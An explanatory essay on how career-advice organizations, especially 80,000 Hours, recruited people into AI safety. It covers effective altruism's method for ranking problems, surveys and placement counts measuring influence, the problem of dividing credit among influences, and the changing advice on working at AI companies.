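# How career-advice organizations shaped the priorities and makeup of AI safety

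## What career-advice organizations do and how they reached AI safety

Career-advice organizations help people choose jobs and get them. Several now steer people toward AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The best known is 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit named after the rough number of working hours in a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Its founders started in Oxford in 2011 and at first talked mostly about charity and high salaries. Within about five years they had decided that AI was probably the most important thing a graduate could work on, and the organization now concentrates on finding people for that work.

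AI safety is small enough for career advice to matter. 80,000 Hours' current guide to choosing a cause, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the intended goals and keeping them under human direction). A few hundred recruits could visibly change a field of that size, and so could a few dozen people choosing one employer over another. Whether career advice had such an effect is a separate question from whether it improved the field.

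### Effective altruism and its test for problems

80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Early on, the movement focused largely on global health, where some treatments relieve far more illness per dollar than others. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used that finding as the basis for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Benjamin Todd, an Oxford student who signed up within about a week of hearing Ord speak, went on to run 80,000 Hours for a decade. Todd explained in an oral history for 80,000 Hours that the idea extended easily from charities to careers, because if one charity can do a thousand times as much good as another, then presumably one job can too.

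To choose among problems, effective altruists ask how large a problem is (scale), how few people already work on it (neglectedness), and how far extra effort would go toward solving it (tractability). The usual formal version multiplies three ratios:

good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more workers) × (% more workers per extra worker)

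The first ratio is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The units in the middle cancel, leaving the quantity on the left. Neglectedness strongly affects the result. One more person adds 0.1% to a field of 1,000 people but only 0.001% to a field of 100,000, so if the other two ratios are equal, a person who joins the smaller field does a hundred times as much good.

80,000 Hours ranks AI risk above climate change on both scale and neglectedness. It argues that loss of control over advanced AI could permanently end humanity's prospects, and that very few people work on preventing it. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on building AI, but the neglectedness test counts only effort spent on the risk. 80,000 Hours accepts that warming will do enormous damage, but it interprets the scientific consensus to mean that civilization would survive even the worst scenarios,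 and it counts about $1.6 trillion a year in climate finance.

The scale part of this test depends heavily on counting people who do not exist yet. 80,000 Hours compares two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but perhaps millions of times worse if future generations count too. Someone who doesn't count future generations, or who doubts that AI could end civilization, can apply the same test and get a different list of priorities. Tractability is also hard to estimate for AI, since nobody can observe how much one more researcher lowers the chance of an event that has never happened.

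### From earning to give to direct work

In February 2011 Todd and William MacAskill, a philosopher also active in Giving What We Can, gave a talk in Oxford on which careers do the most good. In the first half, MacAskill argued for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same job if this person had declined it. If a good applicant turns down a charity job, the charity hires the next one, who is probably almost as good. A bank would also hire someone else, but that person is unlikely to give half the salary away. So a banker who donates may make more difference than a charity worker.

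Todd took the second half and said that research, policy and advocacy could be better still, but by his account nobody remembered that part. About 20 to 25 people attended and perhaps six of them changed careers, though these figures are recollections from an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. A few listeners joined MacAskill to set up an organization called High Impact Careers. It was renamed 80,000 Hours that autumn, which is presumably why the *Timeline of effective altruism* gives October 2011 as the founding date. In November the founders told the press that a banker who donates can do more good than a doctor or charity worker. MacAskill defended the claim on one of Britain's biggest radio programs, and the team wrote the website in a single night before he went on.

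The message about earning to give stuck for years longer than they wanted. 80,000 Hours (2015) published a correction in July 2015, with a straw poll of four staff members on what share of altruistic graduates, open to any career, should earn to give in the long term. Their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. The main reason for these low figures was that money had become easier to find than people. EA organizations reported that they lacked talent more than funds, and the foundation Good Ventures was looking for ways to give away billions. AI was one example. Research on its responsible development had been an obscure niche two years earlier and now had millions from Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

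A month later, Wildeford (2015) disagreed in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, putting the share who should earn to give closer to 50% and perhaps as high as 80%. The evidence for a lower share was fairly thin. It consisted of a poll of four colleagues and employers' own accounts of what they lacked, and 80,000 Hours conceded that the shortage of people might be temporary.

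An adviser's ranking of problems matters much more when the adviser recommends direct work rather than donating. A donor in finance can switch from malaria to AI by redirecting a bank transfer, but someone who retrains as a machine learning researcher cannot switch as easily and needs to know in advance which field to enter and who is hiring.

### How AI came first

80,000 Hours says its focus moved from global poverty to factory farming, then to future generations, engineered pandemics and finally AI. It says the shift to AI came in 2016, when an AI program mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes.

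Its older documents put the beginning earlier. Todd recalled that one reason for founding 80,000 Hours at all was to have an organization that could feature existential risks prominently, meaning risks of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential, while Giving What We Can stayed with poverty. And the recruiting started in 2015. In its annual review for the following year, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that in 2015 it had identified technical AI safety researchers as one of the most pressing "talent gaps" in its community. It had published a guide to the career that year and found 46 people with a relevant technical background who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of its advice. One of them had already taken a job at a leading AGI company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

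Even so, AI was a minor part of what the advice produced. Staff rated 32 career changes from 2015 and 2016 as the most valuable. Only four fell under AI safety or machine learning study, while half were moves into EA organizations. The count of four somewhat understates the interest in AI, because some of those organizations also worked on the long-run future, and 80,000 Hours noted that the most valuable changes take several years to show up.

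Between about 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours emphasized AI so strongly that readers overestimated how much it prioritized the field. In early 2020 a staff member informally polled several highly engaged EA members and compared their answers with colleagues' actual views. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the members thought the organization valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labor to go to AI as it actually did. 80,000 Hours responded by promoting a wider range of problems and using its podcast to air doubts about the focus on AI. It decided against a blunt post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because its earlier post on earning to give had provoked a stronger reaction than it intended. AI safety remained its top priority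 throughout.

80,000 Hours thought by July 2022 that it was now probably underemphasizing AI. Its longest problem profile to date, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, made the case for working on AI risk to newcomers. Forecasters were also coming to expect AGI sooner. The median estimate on the prediction site Metaculus of the time left until AGI has dropped from 50 years to five since 2020. In 2025 the organization made AGI the focus of its proactive work. In September 2026, its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* showed loss of control at the top of the menu of problems and nine AI career paths, from technical research to grantmaking, at the top of the menu of careers.

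### The channels and the other organizations

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours described several ways it reaches people. Its website has problem profiles, which argue for working on a given problem, and career reviews, which describe a line of work and how to get into it. Its podcast consists of long interviews with researchers, officials and others. Since 2025, a separate video team has also made films about AI for YouTube. The website, podcast and videos can reach any number of people at little extra cost.

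The remaining services deal with individuals or with specific jobs. In an advising call, a staff member discusses someone's plans with them and often introduces them to people in the field. There was roughly one call for every seven applications in 2024, so advisers also choose whom to help. The job board lists about 5,000 vacancies a year that staff have picked out as useful in themselves or as preparation. In headhunting, which 80,000 Hours calls sourcing, staff send a hiring manager a list of promising candidates but leave the manager to approach and assess them.

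Other organizations do related work. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which newcomers read about AI safety and discuss it in small groups. MATS is a short, funded research fellowship that pairs newcomers with an established safety researcher. Student clubs at universities hold talks and reading groups, and are often where students first meet others who share their worry about AI. Probably Good gives career advice on a broader range of causes, and Successif helps mid-career and senior professionals move into work on AI risk.

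People often move from one of these organizations to another. A student might hear a podcast episode, join a university group, take a BlueDot course, spend a summer at MATS and then apply for a job from the 80,000 Hours board, though many people skip steps or arrive from elsewhere. 80,000 Hours deliberately helps people make some of these moves. Its job board has a section for courses, fellowships and internships, and its headhunters draw on its network of people whose careers it already knows.

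A sequence like this, which turns interested outsiders into employable specialists, is called a talent pipeline. 80,000 Hours built a small one in 2015 and 2016. It used a web form to find about 50 people who wanted to do AI safety research, then gave them a written guide, individual advice, an online group and a mentor, the machine learning researcher David Krueger. The early stages of a pipeline affect who gets hired, because employers mostly see the people whom earlier selectors let through.

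The word "talent" also misled readers, who took "talent gap" to mean that any able person could easily get hired. The shortage was of particular skills, so 80,000 Hours switched to "skill bottlenecks".

### How advice can shape a field

Advisers often explain or defend their work in terms of career capital, the stock of skills, contacts, credentials and savings that lets a person do more good later. In 2015, the organization 80,000 Hours often suggested management consulting to graduates without a firm plan because it builds flexible career capital, which is useful almost anywhere. By the end of 2017, it thought readers had taken this too far. It now said that consulting and similar jobs were rarely the best start for anyone focused on its top problems, and that most such people should enter a priority field directly or perhaps go to graduate school. The newer advice gets people into AI safety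 sooner, but it probably also means that more of them arrive without having worked anywhere else.

The counterfactual effect of advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Michael Page, a lawyer who was earning to give, left to join the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the parent body of 80,000 Hours, after reading an 80,000 Hours post on talent gaps. Page gave 80,000 Hours an estimate of the chance of still being in law without the organization: 75% at that point and 50% in five years. By this estimate, the advice mostly brought forward a move Page might well have made anyway. Few people can make such an estimate with any confidence, and 80,000 Hours later admitted that it had been too ready to take credit for career changes.

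Advice can change who enters a field, where they go within it, and what they believe when they arrive. The 2016 review has an example of each. 80,000 Hours chose these examples from its highest-rated successes, and the review also asked for donations, so they are evidence of how advice influences people but not of how often it does.

Frances Ding, a Harvard biology student, was heading for medical school. After reading the organization's articles and attending a workshop, Ding concluded that one more doctor was fairly replaceable and that a background in neuroscience and computing could be useful in AI safety. Decisions like this change who enters the field, but whether they also enlarge it depends on the number of jobs available. If that number is fixed, a new entrant who gets a job displaces someone else.

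Nick Robinson was already worried about AI but saw no way to contribute. He found one in a career review of data science, and an 80,000 Hours staff member then helped introduce him to a firm whose leaders hoped to train safety researchers. The advice and the personal contact together determined where he went.

Ben Garfinkel had been skeptical of AI risk. Over dinner at Yale and in later messages, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued that he should take the risk seriously and recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Garfinkel read it and went on to research the politics of AI. This kind of influence is the hardest to measure, because newcomers who pick up a field's assumptions while looking for work in it may not remember where those assumptions came from. It also does not always produce agreement. A few years later, when 80,000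 Hours wanted to air concerns about effective altruism's focus on AI, it chose Garfinkel as its podcast guest.

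## What surveys and placement counts show about influence

Surveys that asked a few hundred people what had shaped their careers, and 80,000 Hours' own records of calls, clicks and hires, are better evidence than hand-picked success stories, which can't show how often advice matters.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

In late 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked people it considered especially promising how they had come to do, or want to do, "longtermist" work, meaning work to benefit the long-run future. For many this meant reducing risks from AI, preventing engineered pandemics or building up effective altruism. Open Philanthropy already funded many of the organizations it asked about and wanted to make better grants.

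Open Philanthropy found people to survey by asking well-connected advisers in each field for names. Some of the advisers worked at organizations the survey covered. Open Philanthropy told the advisers to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization rather than lose that person from the field for good. It invited 242 people, offering each $200 for roughly three hours' work, and 217 answered.

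That is a very high response rate, but the biggest gap in the data comes from who was invited. Rose acknowledged in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was mostly about success stories. Someone who read 80,000 Hours, spent two years applying for AI safety jobs and went back to accounting would probably not have received an invitation, nor would someone who disliked the ideas on first meeting them. The answers therefore show which influences successful people remember, but not what share of the people who encountered an influence went on to succeed.

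Respondents first described in their own words what had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important things. About 38% of the 867 answers named a specific person or one of the organizations, writings and groups that Open Philanthropy was tracking. The others included "EA community" and a supportive family.

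Respondents then rated 34 influences connected with effective altruism from harmful to helpful. "Slightly helped" counted for 1 point, "helped" for 3 and "helped a lot" for 10, and harmful ratings subtracted points on the same scale. Respondents also chose their top three from the list. Together with a count of how often each influence came up in the free answers, these responses gave the foundation four measures of credit. The foundation also calculated versions weighted by a few advisers' guesses about the value of each respondent's future career. An answer from someone with a weight of 100 counted twice as much as one from someone with a weight of 50.

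80,000 Hours was in the top group across these measures. So were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research center at Oxford), and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (an early writer on the dangers of AI) and the philosopher Peter Singer. No single influence got more than 10% of the points. Rose had thought it plausible that a few projects were over a hundred times as influential as the rest, but the points were spread much more evenly.

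Organizations together received 60% to 70% of the credit, books and other writings 20% to 30%, and groups and discussion forums 10% to 20%. These shares exclude conversations with individuals. On the one measure that allowed a comparison, individuals received about 30% of the credit and the organizations' share fell to about 40%. The distinction between individuals and organizations is unclear because Open Philanthropy usually split the credit for coaching by 80,000 Hours evenly between the organization and the coach.

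OpenAI ranked in a second tier, along with the web forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. It scored well on some measures and much less well on others. OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do, so its scores dropped substantially without the weights. Its position partly reflects how highly the foundation's advisers already thought of people with OpenAI jobs. The survey took place before a group of employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

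### Four universities

Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, and 9% had heard of them by 16. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age for them to first hear of these ideas.

Factors other than the quality of student groups explain some of the concentration of AI safety researchers from certain universities. Some groups had existed for longer, and advisers who recommend people they know will tend to recommend people from the places where they have the most contacts. At MIT, plenty of students apparently entered this work without a particularly influential group. Rose named it as a university where a group might achieve much more, yet 7% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey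 2020* had been undergraduates there, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates.

### How far to trust self-reports

The survey offers some direct evidence that people are not very good at explaining their own careers. When respondents wrote freely, local and university groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When they worked from Open Philanthropy's list, these groups dropped to fourth or seventh. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when its name was on the list and 13th or 15th when it wasn't. It suggested mostly ignoring its own ranking because it ran the survey and could see who had written each response.

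Open Philanthropy also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by naming one organization, group or piece of writing among the most important factors in their lives and later ranking a different one above it. People asked whether an organization helped them may instead answer whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten, so it isn't clear which set of answers is more accurate. 80,000 Hours did well in both, which makes its place in the top group one of the more reliable results.

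### Newer surveys

The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal (2026) reported the results for 329 people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. When listing their top four influences unprompted, 25% of respondents named university groups, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The MATS fellowship, still young at the time, got six mentions. The answers mostly concern events between 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of how people enter the field now.

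Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal, a grantmaker at the foundation, published this figure to persuade more people to take up recruiting and training work, but acknowledged two reasons to discount it. Some respondents had come through the organizations that do the recruiting, and the funder of those organizations was asking the questions. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide that recommends such work as a career, omits these caveats. It also describes the respondents as several hundred people in AI safety and gives the figure as "over 60%", whereas Bergal had described a wider group of people working or likely to work on global catastrophic risks.

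The EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities runs, reaches far more people and doesn't require an invitation. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents in 2024 said it had been important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than chose any other factor. It also reports that 34% listed it among the largest recent influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. The figure for getting involved was nearly the same in *EA Survey 2022*, at 58%. Without the respondents who came to the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours, the 59% falls only to 53%.

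This is strong evidence that 80,000 Hours matters to effective altruism. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because many effective altruists work on something else and many safety researchers have never filled in an EA Survey. The survey would miss someone who drifted into the field from a machine learning PhD. It may also be becoming less representative of the field. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter it directly.

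A 2022 user survey is the clearest example of how much the choice of respondents can matter. 80,000 Hours advertised it in its own newsletter and podcast, on its website, and in emails to people it had advised or helped to find a job. Of those who answered, 61% said that 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism, which was to be expected from people recruited this way. The share who had already heard of effective altruism when they found 80,000 Hours was also 61%, so 80,000 Hours did not introduce most respondents to it.

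### Calls, clicks and hires

Records of people's actions avoid some of these problems with memory. 80,000 Hours published the following counts in its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

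Demand for advice grew tenfold in four years while the number of calls leveled off, so the advisers became much choosier. People who got a call in 2024 rated its usefulness 6.03 out of 7 on average. That is a good score, but people can find a call useful without changing their plans.

80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job, volunteer project or grant through its job board in 2024, or one known placement for roughly every 6,800 clicks. Many people never report back, and the organization thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high. The board also lists work in areas such as global health, climate change and animal welfare, so not all of these people went into AI safety. If they had, even 142 a year would be a lot for a field of about a thousand people.

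Employer surveys provide more information about influence than click counts do. For 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025, staff surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come from the job board. The number of weak applicants from the board had also grown since 2024. An employer can compare the board with its other sources of candidates, which an individual job seeker can't. But a strong applicant who clicked through from the board might otherwise have seen the same vacancy on the employer's own website a week later.

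80,000 Hours has tried hardest to count only what it caused in its headhunting work. Between restarting the service in 2023 and its 2025 review, it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. It also reported 15 cases from 2025 in which someone took a role that probably would not have been filled otherwise. In each case, the employer hadn't been considering the person, and the person hadn't applied. This is good evidence that the search led to that particular hire, but much weaker evidence that the employer would otherwise have hired nobody.

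The service has grown quickly since. In August 2026, De Santis reported in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that it had made more than 40 placements since 2025 and run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the latest quarter. According to the same post, about half of the people hired for jobs that 80,000 Hours ran searches for had never been in its database of more than 16,000 candidates, so employers evidently have other ways of finding people even when they have asked for help.

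None of these counts shows how much the field grew as a result, since a new hire may only have displaced the runner-up. The effect then depends on how much better the new hire is than the runner-up. In its guide to fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours argues that this gap is often large, because some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but only a few have the right skills. That may well be true for senior posts, but the placement figures don't separate those from the rest.

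### Dividing the credit

Suppose a physics student hears a podcast episode about AI risk and joins a university reading group because of it. Through the group she learns of a research fellowship, and the fellowship leads to a job in AI safety. Suppose also that every step was necessary, so that if she had missed any one, she would have become a physics teacher.

The podcast, the group and the fellowship then each have a counterfactual effect of one whole career. All three can truthfully tell their donors that they produced a safety researcher, and a donor who adds up the reports will count three researchers instead of one. If each spent $20,000 on her, each will report a cost of $20,000 per researcher, when the real cost was $60,000.

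The Shapley value is a standard way for economists to divide credit so that the shares add up. It gives each of the three influences the average difference it makes when they are added in every possible order. Here only the last one added makes a difference, because the career depended on all three. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. That is a fair split for a joint report, but it is the wrong number for someone deciding whether to close the podcast while the group and the fellowship continue, because closing it would lose the whole career.

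The opposite problem arises when either of two influences would have been enough. If the student would have found the fellowship through either the group or an advising call, removing just one changes nothing. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though she would not have found the fellowship with both removed.

Open Philanthropy's percentages are useful for comparing 80,000 Hours with a student group, and they avoid triple counting because shares of a total can't exceed 100%. But they would still add up to 100% if every respondent would have ended up in the same job anyway, so they are nearly useless for estimating how many careers either organization changed.

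Real careers are more complicated than the example. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Bergal a list of influences that began with a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction at 14. The list also included, in order, a summer program, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours, and a year of internships that Nanda chose over a job at a trading firm. The call helped partly by putting him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never got round to contacting. Bergal presents the story as evidence for recruiting and training programs in general, and 80,000 Hours lists Nanda among the career changes featured on its website. Both have a reasonable claim, but nobody, including Nanda, can know how many of these influences he could have done without.

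An organization can claim credit for only a fraction of each career it may have influenced. 80,000 Hours does this in its guide for BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot can claim the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it. The count of nearly 1,000 is also strange, because the same guide puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Either a very large part of the field has taken a BlueDot course, or the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety job.

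### Influence is not impact

A critic can accept all of these numbers and still think that 80,000 Hours has done little good. Some critics believe AI deserves less priority than the organization gives it, so they see a person who leaves a promising career in global health for AI safety as a loss. Others agree that AI is the most important problem but think 80,000 Hours has sent too many people to companies that are building the dangerous technology. Both groups can see high influence as a bad sign. Surveys of successes also leave out people who gave up donating to look for direct work and never found any.

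The surveys can't answer this objection, because Open Philanthropy picked respondents whose work it already expected to be valuable and then asked what had led them to it. Rose treated the results as one input to grant decisions, alongside other evidence. That is reasonable for a funder that trusts its own judgment of which careers are valuable, but the results give outsiders no reason to share that judgment.

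Defenders of 80,000 Hours can fairly reply to the first group that its audience was never only AI enthusiasts. In its 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents put AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, but 49% said the same of climate change and 47% of poverty and health. Someone who values work on poverty can therefore still value an organization that teaches people to compare careers by how much good they do. This reply is weaker now than in 2022 because the organization has since shifted its proactive work to AGI.

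80,000 Hours responds to the worry about harm by conceding that recruiting can push people into useless or damaging work, but says good outcomes are much more common. It argues that advice mostly prompts people to think harder about their options, and that people tend to notice when a suggestion doesn't suit them. This argument is in some tension with the case for funding the advice, because advisers can take less credit for where people end up if they merely help them think. Noticing that advice doesn't suit you also mainly protects you from a job you would dislike. A researcher who enjoys working at an AI company and is good at it gets no comparable signal about whether the work is making a catastrophe more or less likely.

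## The advice on taking jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours has been encouraging people to work at AI companies for about a decade. In 2017 it recommended DeepMind and OpenAI much as it recommended a university institute. Today it tells readers to avoid most jobs at these companies unless they trust the people in charge, though it still thinks a few are among the most useful jobs anyone could have.

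### Early encouragement

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) introduced a new profile of AI risk when research on the problem received well under $10 million a year. In the 2017 version of that profile, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe, and listed ten organizations that "would be good places to work". Google DeepMind was listed first and OpenAI third. Most of the others were university centers and small nonprofits.

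This was a reasonable list in 2017. OpenAI was two years old, had no commercial product, and had promised to study how to make AI safe and to share what it learned. Wiblin did warn readers that they could do harm, but the warnings were about policy work and publicity. For example, telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals might start an arms race.

The argument from career capital also appeared early. The page for 80,000 Hours' 2017 podcast interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* said that the "exit opportunities" from machine learning were excellent even for people who decided against safety work. Amodei worked at OpenAI then and now runs Anthropic.

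The later *AI safety researcher career review* gave as one example Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a Stanford PhD, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. By then 80,000 Hours had advised over 100 people on this path, and several worked at the companies and institutes it recommended. 80,000 Hours also saw value in safety-minded people joining research teams that did not work on safety, because they could promote concern about safety there, especially if they became managers.

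### The 2023 review

80,000 Hours published a review in June 2023 of working at a leading AI company in any role, including roles unrelated to safety. The review's recommendation was "it's complicated", and 80,000 Hours has kept that wording since.

80,000 Hours thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but it wouldn't say which of them people should join. The people it had consulted held strong and conflicting opinions about that. A reader on the EA Forum urged it to be more opinionated, since the choice of company seemed like a large part of the decision. 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view.

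The review was fairly permissive about jobs that might do harm. 80,000 Hours guessed that advancing AI capabilities (making the systems more powerful) was probably harmful overall, because it left less time to deal with the risks. But it also guessed that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It even supported sometimes recommending jobs that might harmfully advance capabilities, though it said it could easily change its mind. It told people to avoid a fairly small set of jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the company. These were jobs making the training of very large models more efficient, and probably those in marketing, commercialization and fundraising.

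This argument relied heavily on career capital, the skills and connections a person gains from a job. 80,000 Hours considered these more important early in a career than the job's direct effects, which it expected to be small in either direction. A 23-year-old could conclude from this that spending a few years building more powerful models would do almost no harm and teach them a great deal. That conclusion only holds if they later leave for safety work, and the review contained no evidence on how many people do.

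### The unnamed experts

80,000 Hours based the review partly on surveys. For the first, it picked the 22 people it considered best informed, knowing that they disagreed with one another, and asked them whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and their answers appear without names in *Anonymous advice* (Hilton, 2023).

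80,000 Hours has described the result only as a range of views, and the openings of the answers in *Anonymous advice* support that description. One expert saw many considerations of about equal size on both sides. Another began by saying that nobody has a plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world. A third wished the companies would slow down a little, then added a "but". These answers are too conditional for a yes-or-no count to mean much.

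The survey is a useful collection of arguments but weak evidence of what experts think. Half of those invited didn't answer, and the views of those who did may be skewed in either direction. Anonymity may have made respondents franker, but it also hides whether they worked for one of the companies or owned shares in it. By 2024, 80,000 Hours had run two follow-up surveys and upgraded its label for the review from a "medium-depth" to an "in-depth" investigation. The review doesn't include the number of participants in the follow-ups or their answers.

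### The 2024 rewrite

For almost a year, 80,000 Hours changed little in its advice except the vocabulary. In a copy of its article *Should you work at a leading AI company?* from 9 May 2024, "company" has mostly replaced "lab". It still said the three leading companies seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", although OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November and lost the power struggle that followed.

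80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review that same month. When the new version came out in August, Koehler (2024) wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that the past year's events had made the organization more concerned about work at these companies, and that it also wanted to explain why it still thought the work made sense for some people.

The advice changed most on which jobs to avoid. 80,000 Hours' current page, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), starts from the view that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI. It advises against research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, and also against product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations, again unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company's leadership. It recommends jobs in safety research, some governance work, policies for releasing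 models safely, and information security, such as protecting a model from theft.

80,000 Hours also became more willing to judge companies. It now tells readers that Meta, unlike the other three leaders, has not expressed concern about catastrophic risks. It describes how Altman returned to OpenAI after employees threatened to leave, how the company fought to free its business from its nonprofit parent, and how senior safety staff resigned in spring 2024, reportedly because they hadn't received computing power the company had publicly promised them. It refers readers to AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies' safety practices and ranked Anthropic first. It generally advises readers to look at what companies spend and sign, and to discount what their employees say, since companies select people who believe in their decisions.

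The advice on career capital changed the least. 80,000 Hours still thinks that for many people these companies offer some of the best career capital available for AI safety. But it added warnings about several drawbacks. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still owns shares. High pay can make it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreements existed.

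The page has changed only slightly since. In September 2026 it still described the industry "as of summer 2024", with Meta among the four leaders and xAI among the contenders. 80,000 Hours had added that OpenAI's legal struggle continued into 2025, updated the names of some government institutes, and linked to newer podcast episodes and essays.

The age of the page affects its advice as well as its list of companies. 80,000 Hours advises that work done after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning, probably speeds up AI less than work on scaling. But in September 2024, a month after 80,000 Hours rewrote the page, OpenAI released o1, whose reasoning ability came largely from reinforcement learning after the main run, and the other companies soon did the same. An engineer who follows the page today could therefore take a job that speeds up AI more than the page suggests. The page also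 still describes powerful AI as arriving "potentially in the next few decades", although 80,000 Hours reorganized itself in 2025 around the possibility that AGI is only years away. If AGI is that close, people have less time to use what they learn at a company.

### Access to frontier models

The best argument for taking a job at an AI company is that some safety work is much easier there. Employees can study unreleased models, with more computing power and more experienced collaborators. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd argued that a safety technique helps only if somebody works through the details of putting it into a product, and that company staff are in the best position to do that.

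Outsiders also do good work. Todd's example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their users. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, suggested that the need for access depends on the subject. New kinds of bad behavior can appear suddenly in the newest models, so people trying to align those models need to work with them, but researchers who want to understand how models compute their answers can still learn a lot from models that anyone can download. Todd agreed that it depends on the project.

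Critics reply that companies will use safety research to build more powerful and more profitable products. A famous example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to control models, and it then made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance.

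In the discussion under Koehler's post, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought people should ask how much a project advances safety relative to capabilities, rather than whether it advances capabilities at all, because nearly all useful safety work does. For example, making a model more honest makes it both safer and a better product. Yonatan Cale, a commenter who had recommended checking the specific project rather than the team's name, proposed keeping safety results away from the companies. Nanda thought this wouldn't work because the research matters only if the companies use it.

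Nanda is probably right about secrecy. But the ratio is hard to estimate, and a company's own researchers have reasons to estimate it generously. The argument from access is strongest for information security and for tests on unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely do. It is much weaker for research that someone could do at a nonprofit with a public model.

### Influence from inside

In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape an AI company's approach to safety among the main advantages of working at one. It said an employee could become part of the company's "conscience", complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. When 80,000 Hours rewrote the advice, it described this chance as only a bonus that "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job.

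OpenAI's history supports the demotion. Its staff did have power over the company in November 2023, but they used it to bring Altman back. The safety researchers who left the following spring had seniority, their own team and a public promise of computing power, but the company dissolved the team after they resigned. OpenAI stopped pressing people to sign the non-disparagement agreements after a public outcry.

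Speaking up is also harder than most graduates expect. Yanni Kyriacos reported a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23. In a comment on Koehler's post, he called it the hardest thing he had ever done and warned young readers not to assume that they were the right person to speak up. Another commenter had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company, but kept quiet for the rest of the job after some intimidating meetings with human resources.

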